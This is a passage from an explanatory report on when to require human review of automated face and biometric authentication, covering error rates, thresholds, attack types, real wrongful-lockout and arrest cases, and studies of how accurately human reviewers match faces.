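# Human review of automated biometric authentication: when to require it and how to set proportionate thresholds

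## What an automated biometric authentication decision is and how it goes wrong

Biometric authentication confirms a person's claimed identity from a physical or behavioural characteristic, most often a face, a fingerprint or a voice. A system records the characteristic, compares it with a reference for the claimed identity, and accepts or refuses the person. Travellers use it at passport gates, employees use it to unlock work laptops, and bank customers use it when they have lost a password. Software often makes the whole decision within seconds, without anyone checking it. It can let an impostor into someone else's account or keep the rightful owner locked out. Human review, in which a person examines an individual decision and has the authority to change it, is an obvious remedy for both errors. Whether it works depends a good deal on where in the process the error arose.

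### One attempt, step by step

A bank customer has lost her phone and wants to recover her account on a new phone. The bank's app asks for her account number and a selfie. The bank has a photograph of her from the day she opened the account.

The selfie is the biometric sample. Software finds the face in it, aligns it and checks its quality. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows this quality check as a closed loop in which the app requests a new picture if the current one is too dark or blurred. A separate component looks for a presentation attack, an attempt to deceive the sensor with an artefact such as a photograph, a mask or a replayed video. It may set the customer a challenge, such as turning her head.

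If the selfie passes, the software converts it into a template, a string of numbers that summarises the face. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), points out that a template does not look like the face and that only algorithms can read it. So if a bank keeps the templates but deletes the pictures, a human reviewer has no faces to compare. The same is true if the matching happens on the customer's phone and the bank receives only a yes or no.

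The system then compares the new template with the one from the reference photograph and produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the two samples are. If the score is at or above the decision threshold, the system treats the samples as a match and the customer can set a new passcode. If the score is lower, the app refuses her or sends her to a fallback route, such as a visit to a branch. Two samples of the same person are never identical, as the ICO stresses, so the score is always an estimate. Grother describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy. Some systems come with a default threshold, and a bank that keeps it has in effect adopted its supplier's policy.

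### Proofing, authentication and search

The selfie check is biometric verification, a one-to-one comparison with the reference for the identity the customer claims. It depends on identity proofing, which took place when she opened the account. The bank had to establish that she was the person named in her passport, perhaps by comparing her face with the passport portrait. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the NIST document that also sets maximum error rates for such biometric checks, defines identity proofing as establishing, to some degree of assurance, a relationship between someone using an online service and a real-life person.

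Proofing can use the same matching software as later authentication, but its errors last longer. An impostor who passes proofing gets a valid account, and every later selfie they take will match. Account recovery authenticates an existing customer, but it resembles proofing because the customer has usually lost the password or device, so the decision may depend almost entirely on the face match.

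Biometric identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a whole database to find out who a person is or whether they are already in it. A bank might do this when someone applies for an account, to check whether they already have one under another name. The ICO notes that people have used the word "authentication" for both kinds of matching, so anyone drafting a rule should say which one it covers.

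### The error rates and the threshold

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own reference that the system wrongly declares a non-match. The share of accepted customers who are impostors also depends on how many impostors try, so an FMR of 1 in 10,000 does not mean that 1 accepted customer in 10,000 is an impostor.

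Ten invented attempts, five by account holders and five by impostors, show what happens as the threshold moves.

| Score | Who is at the camera | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | account holder | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.91 | account holder | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.86 | account holder | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.78 | account holder | accept | accept | refuse (error) |
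| 0.71 | impostor | accept (error) | accept (error) | refuse |
| 0.62 | account holder | accept | refuse (error) | refuse (error) |
| 0.55 | impostor | accept (error) | refuse | refuse |
| 0.41 | impostor | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0.33 | impostor | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0.20 | impostor | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| | **FMR** | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 0 in 5 |
| | **FNMR** | 0 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

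No threshold sorts all ten correctly, because one impostor scored 0.71 and one account holder only 0.62. Moving the threshold only changes which mistakes the bank makes. A better algorithm or photograph moves the two groups of scores further apart.

Real systems run at far lower false match rates than these. Grother cites Apple's claim of about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID, and its caveat that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13.

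One-to-many searches need their own measure. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of database searches for people who are not in the database that wrongly return a match. If a search of $N$ references behaved like $N$ independent one-to-one comparisons, then

$$\text{FPIR} = 1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

With an FMR of 1 in a million and 100,000 people on file, about 9.5% of searches would return at least one false match. This calculation assumes that comparisons are independent, which isn't strictly true of real databases, but it shows why a threshold that is strict enough for verification can be much too loose for a search.

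### Where the errors come from

When a system refuses the rightful customer, one of the two pictures is often at fault. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of pose, light, expression, blur and resolution within which face recognition can be expected to work. Outside that range, two images of the same person score lower. Bad images can also make the system match the wrong person. Grother shows that pictures of only 32 by 24 pixels can give high scores for different people, and that turning the head sideways raises both error rates. A person looking at the two images will immediately notice a dark or blurred one and can ask for a new one, but that does not mean they can tell who is in it.

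An old reference image also lowers the score because faces change, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the algorithm. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 gave the pair a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would reach, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than 1 in 2 million such pairs would reach. Adolescents are still hard to match. In a one-to-many test of a 2024 algorithm, searches made ten years after enrolment missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who had enrolled as young teenagers. A reviewer can see that one face is younger, check the date of the reference image, and allow for the age difference.

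Lookalikes and twins cause false matches, and raising the threshold is of limited help because their scores overlap with genuine ones. By Grother's figures, about 0.7% of people in the United States are an identical twin and 2.4% a fraternal one. NIST (2022) ran a separate test of whether verification algorithms can distinguish twins. Grother thinks this is one of the few tasks on which people may do better than software, provided the images are good enough, because a person can rule out a match on one small feature, such as a mole, that appears in only one image. However, a reviewer has to suspect a twin before looking for such a feature.

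In a successful presentation attack, the thief holds up a video of the customer, and the software correctly matches the customer's face but wrongly accepts the thief. Source material is easy to find because social media and company websites are full of faces. An injection attack bypasses the camera and inserts forged video between the phone and the bank's server. Temoshok and colleagues say that a biometric comparison does not prevent this, and that attackers use such forgeries against human agents' visual comparisons as well as against algorithms. Someone who only checks whether two images show the same person will therefore let the thief in. To catch the attack, they would have to look for signs such as mismatched skin tone, lag between sound and picture, or traces of a virtual camera, and still images may contain none of these.

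A wrong enrolment record causes the same kind of error. If a clerk attached another person's photograph to the account, or an impostor passed proofing, the reference is false, so the impostor's selfie matches it and the rightful owner's does not. A reviewer who sees only the two images will reach the same wrong result as the software in both cases, though the documents and account history might reveal the error. A morph, a single image blended from two people's faces, is a deliberate version of this problem, since both people can match the same passport. Grother reports that software examining a suspect image on its own does not generalise to unfamiliar morphing methods, and that detection generalises better when a live photograph is available for comparison.

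So a reviewer comparing two images can spot a poor capture or an outdated reference, and sometimes a lookalike. The comparison is nearly useless for detecting a false record, and may be no better for detecting a good forgery. Ordinary FMR and FNMR figures also omit both of these errors, because they are calculated on the assumption that the samples are real and the labels are correct.

### How accurate current algorithms are

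NIST tests face recognition algorithms continuously, and developers may submit a new one as often as every four months. The one-to-one results below come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of the NIST tables as they stood on 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology competes in the evaluation, so it has an interest in how the results are presented, but a rival has the lowest rate in every row. NIST fixes the FMR and reports the resulting FNMR. The median covers one algorithm per developer.

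| Images compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

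The leading algorithms have little room left to improve on good photographs of adults. The best mugshot result was 0.21% in March 2023 and is 0.20% three and a half years later. On kiosk images, the best algorithm fails about 24 times as often as on visa and border photos, even with a more lenient FMR. In 100,000 genuine attempts, that is 3,340 wrongful refusals against 140, and the median algorithm makes 13,170 on kiosk images. The kiosk subjects cooperated, but no operator supervised the capture, and many pictures show a face tilted downwards, cut off at the edge or accompanied by other faces. None of the six tests uses selfies. The kiosk images are probably the nearest to what a bank receives from customers at home, although results from a phone held at arm's length could be better or worse than those from a fixed kiosk.

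A bank should expect its own rates to be worse than the top of the table, partly because it may not be running a top algorithm. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that the newest algorithm from Entrust, a commercial provider, placed 178th on visa and border photos in January 2026, up more than 100 places. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in another update of the same evaluation, the algorithm ranked 112th on pairs of border photos had an FNMR of 1.08%. That is nearly four times the lowest rate in the October table. Older versions also stay in service after their developers have replaced them, so Grother recommends regular upgrades.

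Live conditions add failures that a comparison test does not count. Biometric Update's *HID makes the case for airport biometrics built for real-world conditions*, a report on a webinar by the equipment vendor HID, lists glare that moves with the sun, hats, masks and passengers who crowd into one frame. It also describes a traveller in Indonesia whom automated passport gates refused five times because his T-shirt showed David Bowie's face. HID's representative argued that the gates had worked correctly, since the rules forbid two faces in one passage. The refusals had nothing to do with a similarity score. Retries often let a genuine user through after a bad picture, but not when the cause stays in the frame, and each retry also gives an impostor another chance.

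The test FMR also makes live systems look more accurate than they are. It is measured on pairs of different people of the same sex, but a thief can choose a victim who looks similar, or be the victim's brother. The test FMR is also an average, and at a fixed threshold the rate differs between demographic groups.

### Four points at which a human can enter

A rule that requires "human review" without saying when leaves most of the requirement undefined, because the timing determines which errors the reviewer sees.

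The bank can require human review *before every decision*, so that no selfie unlocks an account until an employee has examined it. The employee sees both false matches and false non-matches, but these are hard to spot among the many correct results, and every customer has to wait.

Alternatively, the bank can use *referral of uncertain cases*, in which software decides the clear cases and the rest go to a reviewer. With the ten invented attempts, referring every score from 0.55 to 0.78 would send four cases to a reviewer and leave six for the software, which would decide them all correctly. This range is called a review band. Real scores don't divide so neatly, and a review band has a serious gap because a convincing replayed video scores above the band and isn't referred. Only some other sign, such as an unfamiliar device or a recent change of address, would bring that case to a reviewer.

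The traveller in the T-shirt needed review *after a refusal* and did not get it. This kind of review can help a customer whom the system has wrongly turned away. It cannot catch an impostor whom the system has accepted, because only refusals are reviewed, and it gives an impostor whom the system rightly refused a new chance to get in by persuading an employee. Reviewers need the power to change the outcome, so staff who only help someone take a better selfie are not reviewing in this sense.

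Finally, people can review a decision through *appeal or audit* after it has taken effect. An appeal requires someone who knows that something went wrong, such as a customer who is still locked out or who finds her savings gone. An audit doesn't require a complaint. The bank samples past decisions, including acceptances, and has someone check them against any other available evidence. This comes too late for the customers in the sample, but a bank that otherwise reviews only refusals has no other routine way to find out how many impostors it has let in.

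## The arguments for and against requiring a human

Privacy groups generally want the law to require human review at one or more of these points, while identity companies would rather decide for themselves when to use it. In several of the best-known failures, though, a person was already reviewing decisions and the wrong decision still stood, so the dispute is not only about whether people or software should decide.

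### People locked out

Pa Edrissa Manjang delivered food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire. The app asked couriers for selfies, which software compared with the picture on the account. Manjang, who is Black, had trouble with the checks, and in 2021 Uber removed him from the platform, citing continued mismatches. He claimed race discrimination at an employment tribunal, with funding from the App Drivers and Couriers Union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator. Uber settled in March 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software worked less well on his face. The EHRC objected that he was given no warning of the deactivation and no clear way to challenge it. Uber answered that its check included human review and that automated face verification was not why he had lost access. If Uber is right, its process already met a bare requirement for human review,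 and Manjang still lost his work.

A much larger case comes from India, where the national identity scheme, Aadhaar, gives each resident a number and stores their fingerprints and iris scans. The state of Jharkhand began requiring ration shops to authenticate people biometrically before handing over subsidised food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on the change, covering 15 million beneficiaries. The requirement alone did not reduce leakage, the share of state-funded food that never reaches beneficiaries. It slightly raised the average beneficiary's cost of collecting rations, and it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an ID with the programme. The state later used the authenticated transactions to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Leakage then fell a lot,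 but so did the benefits people received. The state did not randomise this second reform, so its effects are less certain.

The people who lost most in the experiment had a registration problem, which nobody could have solved by comparing fingerprints. A shopkeeper with authority to override the check could have given them their rice, but that discretion also makes it easier to divert food, which the biometric check was meant to prevent.

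In the United States, ID.me checked the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the American Civil Liberties Union (EPIC and ACLU 2023) complained that state agencies had adopted the system without offering a meaningful alternative. Applicants uploaded documents and took a selfie. If the automated check failed, they waited for hours in an online queue for a "trusted referee", a trained agent who can complete the check by video. The two groups cite evidence, released by congressional committee chairs in November 2022, that ID.me had played down its waiting times. This was identity proofing, so applicants had no existing account to fall back on, and the human reviewer might arrive too late to help. In its 2024 comments on NIST's draft guidelines, ID.me reported that nearly 10 million Americans had proved their identity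 through trusted referees, so the route works for many people once they reach a referee.

### What a reviewer is supposed to add

Biometric software rejects some legitimate customers, and a person who looks at the pictures can let them in. NIST's 2023 draft allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons but one false non-match in 100, and EPIC and ACLU called these limits lopsided because they put security ahead of access. At the false non-match limit, a million genuine comparisons could produce 10,000 wrongful rejections. Retries will correct many of these without staff. The argument for human review is strong for customers whose retries also fail, but much weaker for reviewing every decision, since reviewers also overturn correct ones.

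People whom a system refuses also need a way to contest the decision. EPIC and ACLU asked NIST to require providers to offer an appeal whenever they flag an account as fraudulent, because a claimant who doesn't know the reason for a refusal can't respond to it. The EHRC made much the same complaint about Manjang's case. A company can offer an appeal without reviewing anything in advance. ID.me proposes this for the clearest fraud cases, in which the user would file a ticket to prompt a review. But this leaves the work to the person who is locked out, and a courier without shifts loses money every day the ticket waits.

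A requirement would also give a wronged person someone to hold responsible. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers a Kentucky case in which a detective allegedly relied only on a face recognition match to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraud suspect. Police arrested and jailed Osorio, who later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let him sue the detective, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests on an uncorroborated AI conclusion and that the detective has no automatic immunity at this stage. Osorio has yet to prove his case. His complaint relies on the police department's own policy, which treats a match only as a lead, so he had a written duty to cite as well as a named officer to sue.

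Requiring human review can leave the reviewer taking the blame for choices that managers made, such as which software to buy, where to set the threshold and how long to allow for each case. The reviewer's signature does not show who made those choices.

The last argument concerns groups for whom the software makes more mistakes. EPIC (2024) advised Canada's privacy commissioner that where biometrics risk discrimination, organisations should either use another method or adopt safeguards such as mandatory human review before any decision. If software wrongly refuses one group more often, reviewing refusals will help that group most. But its members will also wait for a reviewer more often, even if reviewers make no mistakes. ID.me concedes this point, telling NIST that separate routes can produce equal access and equal outcomes but not equal treatment. Reviewers may also be biased. An algorithm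 that works equally well for everyone would be better than review. EPIC and ACLU also want NIST to require error figures for each demographic group.

ID.me also objects to how NIST's draft would protect such groups. The draft required trusted referees when a biometric check fails, but only recommended them when a provider can't find an applicant in official or commercial records. The company says record failures are far more common and fall hardest on people with low incomes. ID.me sells biometric checks and wants more of them used, so its comparison needs independent confirmation. But the Jharkhand results also suggest that a rule guaranteeing a human only after a failed match can miss the people whom the whole process excludes most often.

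### What a general requirement would cost

Examining a million selfies for two minutes each takes more than 33,000 hours, most of it spent on customers whom the software has already judged correctly. ID.me, which sells its service to government agencies, warned NIST that their costs would rise significantly unless providers could decide when a trusted referee joins. The company has an interest in keeping that choice, and it gave no figure. The unemployment queues do show what happens when there are too few reviewers. But doing without reviewers shifts the cost to the people whom the system wrongly refuses. They miss a benefit payment or a week's deliveries, and those losses never appear in the company's accounts.

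Reviewers are also inconsistent. People differ in how well they match unfamiliar faces, so whether a customer is accepted may depend on who is on shift, whereas an algorithm with a fixed threshold gives the same result for the same two images every time. This consistency supports equal treatment, but it is little evidence of accuracy. If software wrongly refuses a customer because her reference photograph is old, it will keep refusing her, and a human reviewer is useful because they may reach a different decision.

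Human review also carries a privacy risk. Automated matching can run without any employee seeing a customer's face or passport. Review lets more staff see both, and it forces the organisation to keep images it could otherwise have deleted. ID.me evidently takes this risk seriously, because it asked NIST to require providers to control the devices and premises from which their referees work.

The privacy campaigners EPIC and ACLU want agencies to move towards matching on a person's own device, which leaves the agency with no image for a reviewer to examine. They also want in-person or live help to be available when the technology fails. These demands are consistent, but under them a human would serve only as a fallback and would not review the match itself.

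A reviewer who can admit a legitimate customer can also be persuaded to admit an impostor. ID.me reported in 2024 that, without tools to help them, its agents missed the deepfake in over half of the video calls that used one. It expected those tools to become ineffective within months. The company cited the figure in support of compulsory biometric and deepfake checks and did not explain how it had calculated it. Even so, the figure reflects badly on the company's own staff, and deepfakes have not become easier to spot since.

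Other ID.me figures, however, support human review. About 80% of the fraud attacks it was seeing were scams in which a real person followed an attacker's instructions, and in one 90-day period in 2023 it counted nearly 1.3 million accounts that scammers had targeted. In these scams the rightful customer is at the camera, so the software correctly reports a match. A trained interviewer can ask the customer why they are changing their passcode and whether someone told them to. Social engineering is therefore a good reason to keep untrained help-desk staff from making these decisions, but it doesn't justify removing people altogether.

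### Cases in which someone checked and the error stood

The best-documented failures of human review come from one-to-many searches by police forces and shops, not from authentication.

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Software had compared an image of the burglar with custody photographs and suggested Choudhury as a possible match. His picture was on file because of an earlier mistaken arrest. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that he spent ten hours in a cell before anyone interviewed him. Wilding writes for Liberty Investigates, part of the campaign group Liberty, but much of the account comes from what the police told Choudhury.

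Human review can fail to catch a false match, as Choudhury's arrest shows. Officers compared his face with the suspect's before arresting him and saw enough of a likeness to act. When he later asked the interviewing officers whether the picture looked like him, they laughed. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* gives his description of the suspect as about ten years younger, with lighter skin and no facial hair. Thames Valley Police accepted that bias in the software might have contributed to the arrest, but denied racial profiling because officers had assessed the images first. Choudhury had never been to Milton Keynes and was at work at the time of the burglary, so calling his employer would probably have been more useful than comparing the pictures again.

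Wilding also reports that South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers wrongly arrested after the software ranked him 32nd among possible matches. The ranking is hard to blame for that arrest.

The Sainsbury's cases went wrong at a later step. The supermarket uses Facewatch's system, which compares shoppers with a watchlist of people linked to theft or aggression. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error* reports that staff in south London ordered Warren Rajah out of a store on 27 January 2026 and confiscated his purchases. Another man in the store had triggered the alert. Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph of himself to learn that he was not on its database. On 6 August, managers at another London branch told Matt Arnold to leave, although he had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card.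 IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* (2026) reports that both companies again blamed the staff and said the software had correctly identified somebody else. Arnold says he saw his own face circled in red on a monitor as he left, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

Sainsbury's advertises 99.98% accuracy and says a trained colleague reviews every alert. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, the percentage covers two algorithms and a human verification stage, but not what happens after the alert reaches a shop worker's device. It therefore excludes the step where, by the companies' own account, both mistakes happened. Facewatch and Sainsbury's have a commercial interest in blaming that step, because the supermarket was planning to extend the system from about 55 stores to more than 200 by Christmas.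 Asked who is liable for errors, Facewatch told TechRadar for *‘Shaking from head to toe’* that it is responsible for its technology and processes, and retailers for how their staff treat customers. Each company can therefore point to a reviewer, while the shopper struggles to find anyone who will take responsibility for the whole process.

In November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published an inspection of how forces search stored photographs for suspects, which gives a broader picture than individual scandals can. HMICFRS calls the searches a valuable and proportionate tool when officers use them appropriately, in its announcement of the report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. But some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match through further enquiries. Inspectors found a small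 number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports a Home Office survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the proportions among all eligible users could be quite different.

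Few forces were checking their own searches properly. LBC reports that forces must audit 1% of their records. Two had audited the required number and ten had audited more, but 22 had sent in incomplete figures or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor.

A bank's selfie check differs from a police search in how hard the comparison is and in whom the errors harm. A search of 19 million photographs picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect, so an officer often faces a harder comparison than a bank employee with one customer and one reference image. A false match in a police search harms someone who never knew the search took place, whereas in authentication it harms the account holder. A false non-match in authentication harms the person at the camera, who knows that something has gone wrong and can take another picture or produce a document.

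The way people respond to a result does carry over. Officers treated a suggestion as a finding, shop staff acted on an alert without checking whom it concerned, and most forces could not show that they had audited their searches. A bank using one-to-one matching could make all of these mistakes, but nobody can tell from the police and supermarket cases how often it would.

### False reassurance

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, thinks we should expect such failures. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the person who has the final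 say, which lets both the agency and its supplier escape responsibility for the harm.

A later case from British policing closely fits this argument. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that the algorithm behind the Police National Database returned more false matches for some demographic groups at the setting then in use. Eastern Eye gives false positive rates from Home Office research of 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. Police leaders raised the threshold, which reduced both false and successful matches. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that forces then complained of getting fewer potential suspects. The forces had argued that the bias posed little risk because human operators would make the final decision about any arrest. The National Police Chiefs' Council lowered the threshold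 again in November 2024, the same month it had told chief constables of the increase. Choudhury was arrested 14 months later, although the inspectorate could not establish with certainty that the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

Reviewers were part of the case for a setting that produced more errors. The same could happen at a bank that lowers its decision threshold because it expects staff to catch the impostors. Its customers are safer only if staff catch more impostors than the additional ones the lower threshold lets through. A regulator should therefore compare the bank's whole process with the stricter automated system it could have run instead. Comparing it with the same low threshold and no reviewer would overstate the benefit to customers.

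Green's critique applies only partly to identity checks. Many government algorithms make predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, that nobody can verify when the decision is due. An identity check has a right answer at that point, so a bank can slip test cases with known answers into its reviewers' queue and count how many they get right. The bank can then measure the value of review instead of assuming it.

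Green does not want agencies to leave decisions to software alone, either. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. A duty to provide human review is compatible with this proposal if the operator must also prove that its reviewers improve the decisions. Without that proof, all of Green's objections to the duty apply.

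### Review only in high-risk cases

A middle option between a general duty and no duty is to require review only where an error would do serious harm or the attempt itself looks suspicious. ID.me accepts a version of this. It told NIST that a trained person, though not necessarily a trusted referee, should review ambiguous signs of fraud. Where the evidence is overwhelming, as with bots and criminal organisations, it wants to designate the account as fraudulent automatically. *Enabling Beneficial and Safe Uses of Biometric Technology Through Risk-Based Regulations* (2024), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), argues more broadly that rules should follow the risk of each use and not treat all biometric technology alike. CIPL is a think tank funded by its member companies, including some that such rules would regulate.

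A strong argument for the compromise is that it sends fewer cases to a person. The operator spends less and exposes fewer images, and reviewers can take longer over each case. They can also specialise, which matters if they have to recognise a frightened customer reading from a scammer's script.

But whoever defines "high-risk" can define it narrowly enough to avoid the duty. Under ID.me's proposal, the provider would judge when the evidence is overwhelming. If the system mistakenly flagged a genuine customer with high confidence, nobody would review her case unless she complained. The EU's AI Act raised a similar problem. In September 2023, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, joined more than a hundred other organisations in asking legislators to close a loophole that would let developers decide whether their own systems counted as high-risk. The final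 Act still lets developers make that assessment, but only under listed conditions, and they must document it.

Supporters of risk-based rules can reply that legislators don't have to let operators define high risk. A regulator could list the cases that a person must always review, let companies add to the list but not remove from it, and guarantee everyone else an appeal. An operator could still adjust a score or a fraud signal so that fewer cases meet the definition. The police chiefs changed their threshold twice within a month, which shows how easily such a setting can be moved. Without outside checks, the high-risk group can shrink year after year, and only the people locked out will notice. Someone outside the operator would therefore have to see these settings and sample the cases that software decided alone.

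## How accurate human reviewers are, alone and with a machine

Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if the person gets more of them right than the software would. Psychologists have run many experiments on this, mostly with faces, and the results are discouraging. People are extremely good at recognising someone they know but much worse at matching two pictures of a stranger, and they may not notice this weakness because recognising friends comes so easily.

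### Passport officers and strangers

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Each officer saw 34 students in person, one at a time. A laptop showed the officer either that student's photograph or, about half the time, a photograph of another student who looked similar. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph matched. The students could not see the screen, so their behaviour could not reveal a mismatch. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones.

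Real impostors might do better than that. The photographs were only a few days old, and the experimenters had to pick each lookalike from just 17 students of the same sex. A thief with a list of stolen accounts has far more choice. But an officer in a real interview can take longer than ten seconds and ask for other documents.

The officers had been in the job for more than eight years on average, but the long-serving ones were no more accurate than recent recruits. Nearly all had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature. On a standard test of 40 pairs of photographs, 30 officers averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general population. White and colleagues suspect that officers fail to improve because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a later study of face matching, reports a gain of about 6% from courses lasting hours or days,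 though some courses produce no improvement.

Individuals differed by far more than that. Some officers made no mistakes, while others got fewer than 70% right on tasks where they could expect to get 50% by guessing. These differences persist from one test to the next, so an employer can test applicants and hire those who do well.

Older photographs shift people's mistakes towards rejecting genuine pairs. Two years after the first test, 27 officers and 38 students compared new pictures of the same people with the old ones and with their current official ID. Together they rejected 29% of the genuine pairs but accepted only 11% of the mismatched ones. If software refuses a bank customer because her reference photograph is out of date, a reviewer who looks only at the two faces will tend to make the same mistake.

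### Shortlists chosen by software

In 2015 some of the same researchers tested people who check the output of face recognition software (White, Dunn and colleagues, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*). When someone applies for an Australian passport, software searches existing passport photographs for the faces most like the applicant's, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the applicant under another name. The study copied this task using real passport photographs. Each participant saw 180 shortlists of eight faces for up to 18 seconds each, and half the lists contained an earlier picture of the applicant.

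| Participants | Number | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Passport officers who do these checks | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% but never caught a fraud. The examiners missed the applicant's face about as often as everyone else, but scored higher because they picked the wrong face less often. The study had only seven examiners, so White and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was talent, training or years of discussing cases together. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, scored 76% on a test of the same kind. That was higher than the examiners' 69%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

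These error rates do not apply to a selfie check. The officer had to rule out eight strangers whom the software had picked from more than a million people because they resembled the applicant. Two-thirds of the applicants were children, adolescents or young adults, and the two pictures of each older adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average.

An impostor reaches the bank's reviewer only if his face scores high enough to fall in the review band, so the impostors the reviewer sees tend to resemble the customers they are impersonating. A reviewer who does well on randomly paired strangers may therefore do much worse on the cases the bank refers.

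### Combining two independent judgements

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a study in which they judged photographs without reviewing the software's answer. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared 184 people with four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017. NIST, which led the study, lists 87 trained facial examiners, 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. Everyone rated 20 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale for how likely they were to show the same person.

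The facial examiners did significantly better than the untrained groups, and the best algorithms did about as well as the examiners. Individual accuracy in every group ranged from about 50%, which is near random guessing, to 100%, according to the University of New South Wales, where one of the researchers works (UNSW, 2018). The researchers also combined each person's ratings with those of another person or an algorithm. One examiner combined with the best algorithm beat either alone, and also beat two examiners combined. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a later study of how to present software's advice, describes the accuracy of the examiner and algorithm together as perfect. Twenty pairs are far too few to show how often such a combination would fail in a bank.

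A little algebra shows why combining helps. Suppose that a person and an algorithm each give every pair a number, on scales where their random errors have a standard deviation of 1. Let $d_H$ be the gap between the person's average for genuine pairs and their average for impostor pairs, and $d_M$ the same gap for the algorithm. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the gap for the average of the two numbers, measured against its own random error, is

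$$d_{\text{avg}} = \frac{d_H + d_M}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

For two equally good judges with unrelated errors ($\rho = 0$), averaging widens the gap by 41% because some of their errors cancel out. For example, a shadow that misleads one judge often does not mislead the other. With $\rho = 0.5$ the gain is only 15%, and with $\rho = 1$ there is no gain because both always make the same mistake. Two examiners who learned the same methods probably share more errors with each other than with an algorithm, which would explain why the mixed pair did best.

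By the same formula, averaging with a weaker judge can be less accurate than using the better judge alone. If their errors are unrelated, averaging helps only when the weaker judge's gap is at least 41% as large as the better judge's. The minimum rises to 73% when the errors are correlated at $\rho = 0.5$.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found the same pattern in real data. They averaged a neural network's scores for 84 pairs of faces with the ratings of each of 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen impostor pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.947. Averaging improved on that score as long as the person's AUC was no more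 than 0.092 below the network's, which means at least 0.855. For most people below that level, the average was worse than the network alone.

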